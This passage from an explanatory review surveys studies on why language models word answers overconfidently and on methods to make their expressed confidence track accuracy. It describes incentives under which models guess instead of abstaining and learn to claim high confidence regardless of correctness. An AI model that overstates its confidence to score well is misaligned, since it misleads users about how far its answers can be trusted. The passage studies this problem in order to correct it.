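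| Examples in the prompt | Right when GPT-3 used the marker | Right when it used none |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges for low confidence | 73.8% | 82.9% |
| Boosters for high confidence | 79.9% | 78.9% |

GPT-3 learned to give somewhat useful hedges, but its boosters were almost unrelated to accuracy. It used boosters more when its probabilities were concentrated on fewer answers, so they reflected something about its internal state. The test was small and GPT-3 is now a very old model. Still, the result suggests that it may be harder for models to learn when to sound certain than when to sound doubtful, even from examples chosen to match their confidence.

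### Learning from people's preferences

After pretraining, developers train a model on sample replies. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. Developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly, so any bias in the reward model can affect their style.

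Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study, which reported a 47% error rate for boosted answers, also compared models before and after RLHF. The original GPT-3 and a version trained only on sample replies used more hedges than boosters, while a version with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its original and chat versions, although its chat training included both sample replies and RLHF. These comparisons suggest that RLHF changes how models express confidence, but the versions may also have differed in other ways.

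To look for a bias, Zhou and colleagues gave an open-source reward model questions about capital cities, followed by reply openings such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Reward models usually convert scores into predicted choices with this formula:

Chance that people choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This reward model scores plain replies 5.89 higher than hedged ones, which would imply that people choose the plain reply about 99.7% of the time. In the datasets behind the model, people's actual choices were much more even. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, so a hedged text won about 47% of the time (4.47 ÷ 9.49), where 50% would show no preference.

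The reward model may have exaggerated a small bias in the data. But the test replies contained little besides the marker, while raters compared complete texts that differed in content. Some hedged texts may have lost because they were less accurate or less helpful, and the counts can't separate these reasons from a dislike of hedging.

Boosters were also slightly less common in chosen texts than in rejected ones (2.72% against 2.95%), although Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favour them. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones, and hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. This pattern explains a preference for plain answers better than the use of phrases such as "I'm certain". Readers rely on plain answers almost as readily as on boosted ones, so a bias against hedges is enough to make a model sound more confident.

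### Testing the reward directly

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to confidence expressed in numbers instead of words. They added a confidence rating from 7 to 10 to one copy of a reply and a rating from 0 to 3 to an otherwise identical copy. Reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the reply.

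The researchers then tested whether the bias affected a language model trained with such rewards. They trained several versions of Llama 3 8B. For some versions, a fraction of the training prompts asked for a confidence score. For one version, they first corrected the reward model by training it to favour high confidence in better replies and low confidence in worse ones.

For another version, they removed the confidence score before the reward model judged the answer, then adjusted the result, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

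Final reward = reward for the answer + 2 × (reward for the answer − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

If the model gave a confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores one point above the recent average gains another 0.8 points, and one that scores a point below it loses 0.8. The model therefore benefits from claiming high confidence only when its answer seems better than usual.

The table averages the published results for answers without step-by-step reasoning on six question sets.

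| Version of Llama 3 8B | Training prompts asked for confidence? | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | Not applicable | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary reward | No | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| Ordinary reward | Yes | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| Corrected reward model | Yes | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| Adjusted reward | Yes | 0.334 | 0.542 |

The third and fourth rows are the most useful comparison because they share the same prompts but have different reward models. With the ordinary reward model, AUROC fell almost to chance, as it would if the language model learned to claim high confidence regardless of the answer. The corrected reward model gave a lower calibration error on all six question sets, with similar accuracy. This is good experimental evidence that a biased reward can make a model's stated confidence less informative.

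The second row is weaker evidence that ordinary preference training does the same. Leng and colleagues say such training harms calibration, but in this comparison the average calibration error fell slightly, partly because accuracy rose on most of the question sets. The reward model's bias towards high numbers can affect training only if replies include those numbers, and these training prompts did not ask for them. Replies contain hedges and boosters even when prompts don't ask for them, so a bias about wording could have more effect in ordinary training, though Leng and colleagues did not test this.

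### Scoring that favours guesses

Most tests of language models count the share of questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. If it has a 20% chance of being right, its expected scores are:

Guess: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

Abstain: 0

A penalty of one point for wrong answers reverses the result:

Guess: 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

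Abstain: 0

The larger the penalty for a wrong answer, the more likely the model needs to be right before a guess is worthwhile. If *p* is the chance of being right and *L* is the penalty, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
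| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Answering beats abstaining above | 0% | 50% | 75% |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its marking guide an abstention might still score lower than a fair reply containing a false claim. Developers use such scores when they choose data, methods and models, so the scoring could favour guessing even if no one intends it.

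*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how judging models by accuracy alone can put a safer model at a disadvantage. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5 mini made many fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A developer who compared only accuracy would have preferred o4-mini.

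In a test of a simple way to reduce errors, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The method would therefore lower their scores on a test that measures only accuracy.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful change, but not that these scores caused the models to guess. To test that, researchers would have to develop otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. The incentive also doesn't determine what developers release, since OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though it often abstains.

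Scoring explains guessing more directly than it explains tone. If a grader accepts both "It's Dodoma" and "It's probably Dodoma", a model could guess at every question, hedge all its doubtful answers and still get the highest possible score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that there are many ways to signal uncertainty and say that their analysis concerns the broader choice of what to say.

Scoring can push models towards confident wording if graders mark hedged answers more harshly. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, and a grader wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers that contain a hedge. The expected score is 0.60 for a plain answer but 0.54 for a hedged one. Graders sometimes reject correct answers when they appear in longer sentences, but nobody has measured how much this discourages hedging during a model's development.

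Scoring that favors guessing over abstaining can increase the number of confident errors, even if it has no direct effect on tone. A model that guesses more gives more wrong answers, and a bias against hedges makes it more likely to state them plainly. Together, the two pressures would produce more confident errors than either would alone.

### Confidence in an answer it has already given

The chat format may add to overconfidence after training is complete. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, from June 2026, separated the effect of this format from the effect of training. It compared original and chat versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, using the probabilities the models gave to the four options. Average calibration error was 0.06 for the original models, 0.19 for the chat versions without the chat format, and 0.22 for the chat versions with it.

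Most of the increase therefore came from training after the initial stage, and a smaller part came from the format. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because the chat versions were also trained on sample replies and other data.

In the main experiment, the researchers placed the same answer either in the model's own message or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was. They did this for each of the four options, so the model's "own" answer was often one it would not have chosen. They measured confidence in three ways. The table shows how many percentage points higher it was when the answer appeared in the model's own message.

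| Measure of confidence | Average for six open-weight models | Range across the six | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is "true" | 15.8 | 7.0 to 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 to 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 2.5 to 46.1 | 22.2 |

The researchers call this an "ownership bias". If a tendency to please the user were the main influence, the models should have been more confident in the user's answers. The bias also appeared on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU. But it varied widely between models and had almost no effect on the percentages given by Llama 3.1 70B.

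The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it. This would be partly reasonable in normal use, because a model's own answer is more likely to be right than an option picked at random. The experiment removed that advantage by attributing every option to the model, including three wrong ones for each question, so it may exaggerate how much the bias harms calibration in normal conversations.

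The researchers also worded the request for a percentage differently, referring to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. The change in confidence may therefore come partly from this wording and not only from the position of the answer.

Ownership explains only part of the models' overconfidence. Even when the four options appeared as the user's answers, the models' confidence in them added up to an average of about 135% to 243%, depending on the measure, instead of 100%.

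This bias can't explain the wording of an answer's opening either, because the models reported their confidence only after the answer was in the conversation. It could affect later sentences, where a model explains or defends a claim it has just made, but the study did not examine those sentences.

### How strong the evidence is for each cause

The best evidence for a cause comes from changing it while keeping everything else the same. The table compares what researchers changed with what they measured.

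| Proposed cause | Most direct experiment | What it measured | Evidence about ordinary tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of training text | Zhou changed the examples in a prompt | Accuracy of answers with and without markers | Counts of phrases in training text |
| Preference training | Leng and colleagues changed the reward | Stated numeric confidence | Comparisons of models before and after training, reward scores and raters' choices |
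| Scoring | Kalai and colleagues made models abstain when their answers disagreed | Right and wrong answers | None |
| Ownership | The June 2026 study changed whose message contained the answer | Confidence reported afterwards | None |

Preference training has the strongest support as a cause of confident wording. Leng and colleagues showed experimentally that a biased reward can distort the confidence a model states, and Zhou and colleagues found a bias against hedges at two points in the process. The evidence that this bias changes ordinary wording is still correlational. Imitation is a plausible reason for plain statements, but nobody has retrained a model on pretraining text with a different tone. The argument that scoring is a cause rests on sound arithmetic and a survey of tests, and it applies mainly to guessing.

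A more direct test would train two copies of one model on the same preference data, except for the pairs in which one reply contains a hedge. For those pairs, one copy would learn from people's original choices and the other from choices balanced so that hedged replies won half the time. Researchers would then ask both copies ordinary questions without mentioning confidence. If the second copy hedged more, the raters' bias would be a cause of firm wording. Comparing how often its right and wrong answers contained hedges would show whether the extra hedges were useful.

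## Can wording be made to track accuracy?

Attempts to fix models' wording also test whether firm wording is mostly a habit of expression or reflects a limit of knowledge. If it is a habit, a fix should make the model hedge more on wrong answers in particular, not just more often overall. The fixes already described, MetaFaith's prompts and Ji and colleagues' adjustment of activations, gave some support to each explanation.

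### Telling a repair from uniform hedging

Calibration error can fall in either case, so it can't show which one has happened. In the worked example from the section on measurement, a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and hedges 6 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Readers assume its unhedged answers are 95% likely to be true and its hedged ones 50%.

Suppose one repair softens every answer. Plain answers now begin with "I think", which readers take to mean a 65% chance of being correct, and hedged answers now say "it might be", which they take to mean 35%. A second repair keeps the original plain and hedged wording but hedges 34 of the 40 wrong answers and 12 of the 60 right ones.

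| Version | Average decisiveness | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 0.278 | 0.575 | 0.312 |
| Everything softened | 60% | 0.010 | 0.575 | 0.231 |
| Hedges moved to wrong answers | 74% | 0.143 | 0.825 | 0.170 |

Softening every answer almost eliminates calibration error, but AUROC stays the same because the answers keep their order. The second repair has a much larger calibration error, but it flags 34 of the 40 errors instead of 10. A study that reports only calibration error would therefore rank softening first, although the second repair is more useful for deciding which answers to check.

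### The chatbot of 2020

Mielke and colleagues made an early attempt to make wording track accuracy in BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook built for casual conversation. BlenderBot got only 4.8% of trivia questions right. It answered 29.45% of the questions confidently, and only 14% of those answers were correct.

They first trained a small network to predict whether BlenderBot's answer to a question was right, using the activations BlenderBot produced for the question and answer. The network learned from BlenderBot's replies to 50,000 trivia questions. A program had graded each reply by checking whether it contained the official answer.

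They then trained BlenderBot to follow a label specifying how confident to sound. After the first stage of training, changing the tone often changed the answer too. When instructed to sound confident, the chatbot correctly answered only 57% of the questions it had originally got right. In a second stage, it also received its original reply and a label indicating whether to keep the same answer, which raised the figure to 88%.

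In the finished system, the chatbot answered, the predictor estimated the chance that the answer was right, and the chatbot reworded its reply. It sounded confident if the estimate was above 0.375 and hedged otherwise. When asked what kind of animal a frogmouth is, the original chatbot named a type of reptile. The finished system replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." A frogmouth is a bird, so both answers were wrong, but the second was appropriately hedged.

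The table gives the results for 3,793 test questions. The last three rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
| Confident answers that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Right answers worded confidently | About 80% | About 15% |
| Wrong answers worded confidently | About 25% | About 1% |
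| AUROC, confident against all other replies | About 0.77 | About 0.57 |

Confident answers became nearly three times as likely to be right, partly because of the predictor. A random 72 of the original confident answers would have included about 10 right ones, compared with the 28 the system achieved. But AUROC fell, because the repaired chatbot also hedged most of its right answers. The original chatbot's AUROC is higher partly because it replied nearly 1,200 times that it didn't know, but without those replies it would still be about 0.70.

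The cut-off explains much of this loss. Mielke and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest share of correct answers among the confident ones, and very few answers passed it. The predictor's estimates covered a range of probabilities, but the system reduced them to two kinds of wording. The extra hedging did little harm for this chatbot, since only about 4% of its hedged replies were right. The same policy would be harmful in a model that is usually right.

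A separate language model that saw only the text predicted correctness about as well as the predictor that used the chatbot's internal states. Both had an average error of about 0.16 on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 0.19 for always predicting the chatbot's overall accuracy. The repair may therefore have relied on which questions and answers looked doubtful, rather than on information in BlenderBot's internal states. Mielke and colleagues tested the repair only on trivia, so it is unknown whether it would work on other questions.

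### Long answers that support good forecasts

A long answer makes many claims, so it has no single level of confidence to compare with its accuracy. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its answer can then give well-calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, they sampled several paragraphs from the model on each topic and had Claude 2 combine them into one, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the summary would give roughly those odds. They then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

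The second step was reinforcement learning. A simulated reader used the model's paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the model received this reward:

Reward = ln(probability the reader gives to the true answer)

In one paragraph, the model gave a 75% chance that the book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples is *Treasure Island*, and a 15% chance that it is *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. *Treasure Island* is correct, so if a reader adopted those probabilities, the model's reward would be ln 0.75, or −0.29. If *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* had been correct, the reward would have been ln 0.15, or −1.90.

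This reward is highest on average when the confidence the text conveys matches the model's accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 60% of the time. If the text leads readers to give that answer a 95% probability, the average reward is −1.23. If it leads them to give 60%, the average is −0.67, the highest possible.

For comparison, Band and colleagues trained another version of Llama, rewarding only correct answers. The table shows both versions. Simulated readers, who were told to ignore what they already knew, made the forecasts in every row except the second.

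| Questions | Accuracy, rewarded for correctness | Accuracy, rewarded for forecasts | Calibration error, rewarded for correctness | Calibration error, rewarded for forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| *Jeopardy!* | 64.1% | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.088 |
| School science | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
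| Biomedicine | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Claims in biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

Calibration error fell sharply without loss of accuracy. But in the comparison version, calibration error almost exactly equaled the share of wrong answers, which means readers took nearly every answer as certain, so almost any hedging would have reduced the error.

Band and colleagues recognised that uniform hedging could also score well, so they plotted accuracy at each level of confidence. On trivia, readers' confidence covered a wide range and accuracy rose with it, so the wording helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The main results don't include an AUROC, so the size of that benefit is unclear.

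The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. Llama was trained on trivia, and its calibration error was twice as high on school science as on trivia, and three times as high on biomedicine. If all of that error was overconfidence, readers' average confidence fell only from about 76% on trivia to 73% on biomedicine, while accuracy fell from 65% to 39%. The model seems to have learned a general level of caution that suited trivia and adjusted it very little for a harder subject.

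The calibrated model's answer served readers better on one question and worse on another. When asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the comparison model wrongly stated as fact that it was the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated model gave the Maxim gun 50% and the correct answer, the silencer, 25%, so a reader at least learned of the silencer. But when asked which gene is usually mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, the comparison model correctly named HEXA, while the calibrated model gave HEXA 70% and an unrelated gene 30%. Some of the calibrated model's higher accuracy on biographies came from making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right but give the reader less information.

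### Rewriting an answer to match a better signal

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, from May 2026, describes a method that rewrites a model's answers without changing the model. The researchers tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b, on exam questions, reading comprehension and common misconceptions. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took one answer from the largest group.

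They then estimated how likely that answer was to be right, using one of three signals: the tone of the original answer, its token probabilities, or the share of the 20 answers in the largest group. Because all three tend to be too high, they corrected the estimate with a standard method called Platt scaling:

Corrected confidence = σ(*w* × logit(original confidence) + *b*)

The logit function converts a probability into log odds, and σ converts it back. The researchers chose *w* and *b* to fit the first 30% of each question set and tested on the rest. Language models had rated a list of hedging phrases. A search found the five phrases closest to the corrected confidence, and another model used them to rewrite the answer.

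As long as *w* is positive, the correction keeps answers in the same order, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. Any rise in AUROC must come mainly from the signal. The table averages the published results over the five models and three question sets.

| Wording | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Model asked to hedge if uncertain | 0.57 | 0.28 |
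| Rewritten to match original tone, corrected | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Rewritten to match token probabilities, corrected | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Rewritten to match repeated sampling, corrected | 0.63 | 0.15 |

The third row shows a real case of the uniform-hedging problem. The correction cut calibration error by about 40%, but the wording of the rewritten answers didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better. When repeated sampling was the signal, calibration error was only slightly lower, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.63.

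This last result is the clearest evidence here on whether the mismatch comes from how models word their answers or from a limit in the signal available to them. The models' answers varied more across repeated samples when they were wrong, and their original wording hardly reflected this, so part of the mismatch came from wording. But the repeated-sampling signal had an average AUROC of only about 0.65, and the rewritten wording already conveyed nearly all of it, so better phrasing could add little. Further progress would need a better signal, particularly for false answers that a model repeats every time.

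The correction also improved calibration when the researchers fitted it on one question set and applied it to another on a different subject. Average calibration error fell in every pairing, by about 30% or more with repeated sampling. This test is easier than the one used on Llama, because the system samples 20 new answers to every question and carries over only the two numbers in the formula. The researchers don't report AUROC for these transfers.

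The readers in this study were three small language models. Their ratings correlated well with people's on a separate set of sentences (0.85), but they were told to score sentences without hedges towards 100. This instruction makes the original answers look more overconfident than they would to a more sceptical reader, and so favours any method that adds hedges. The instruction has less effect on AUROC.

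Rewriting can also make correct answers sound doubtful. On the questions about common misconceptions, the original answers sounded about 83% sure and were right 49% of the time. Closing that gap means lowering the average expressed confidence by 34 points. Because confidence after rewriting only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.66), many of the softened answers must have been right. The study measures whether rewriting kept an answer's meaning, but not how many correct answers it would lead readers to doubt.

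### Rewarding honest confidence

The reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason usually rewards right answers and ignores confidence, so it favours guessing in the same way as most tests do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which the model also states a numerical confidence and loses reward in proportion to its Brier score. With correctness as 1 or 0, this gives:

Reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

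Under the usual reward, a model with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.20, whatever confidence it states. Under this one, its expected reward is 0.04 if it states 20% and −0.45 if it states 90%. The model can therefore still give its best guess and have a positive expected reward, provided it states low confidence. The researchers prove that the reward is highest for a model that is both accurate and well calibrated, although training may not produce such a model.

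*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a similar approach, giving confident answers a large reward if they are right and a heavy penalty if they are wrong. Both methods train the confidence numbers a model states, not its wording. Better numbers may not improve hedges, since in Mazzaccara and colleagues' experiment the same internal change affected wording and ratings differently.

In their June 2026 work, Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence in each sentence as a number. A second model then replaces the numbers with suitable hedges. The main reward is for matching the stated confidence to the model's internal confidence, which they estimate by repeated sampling. Smaller rewards cover correctness, format and calibration against the facts.

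They also ask the model to predict what share of its confidence scores match its internal confidence, and compare the prediction with the actual share:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 90% and the true share is 50%, *Z* is 0.84. When a reply earns a higher faithfulness reward than the model's other replies to the same question, training multiplies that advantage by 1 + *Z*. Such a reply therefore has more influence on what the model learns if the model also judged itself accurately.

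The table compares this method with others, using scores on cMFG*, the revised measure of faithfulness, averaged over ten question sets. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trains a model without reinforcement learning, on example answers with hedges that match the model's internal confidence.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, cMFG* | Llama, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, cMFG* | Qwen3, accuracy |
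|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without *Z*, numbers only | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Full method, numbers turned into hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

After training only on PopQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure subjects, the full method scored at least 0.80 on every question set, including mathematics. Faithfulness therefore carried over to new kinds of question much better than Band and colleagues' calibration did. However, matching wording to a model's own confidence doesn't require knowing how accurate the model is on the new subject.

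As an earlier section showed, a model can score 0.8 or more on cMFG* with wording that never varies, so these averages don't prove that the models hedge in the right places. A breakdown of the PopQA results is more convincing, because the trained models' stated confidence matched their internal confidence about equally well at every level from low to high, which unvarying wording could not do. But the models were trained on PopQA, and the main results include no AUROC for how well the new wording separates right answers from wrong ones.

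Training of this kind can also make a model's answers less accurate. Liu and colleagues chose 2,000 training examples by asking each model to rate how well its wording matched its confidence, then taking the examples it rated highest and lowest. When they used random examples instead, Qwen3-8B's cMFG* still rose from 0.54 to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.
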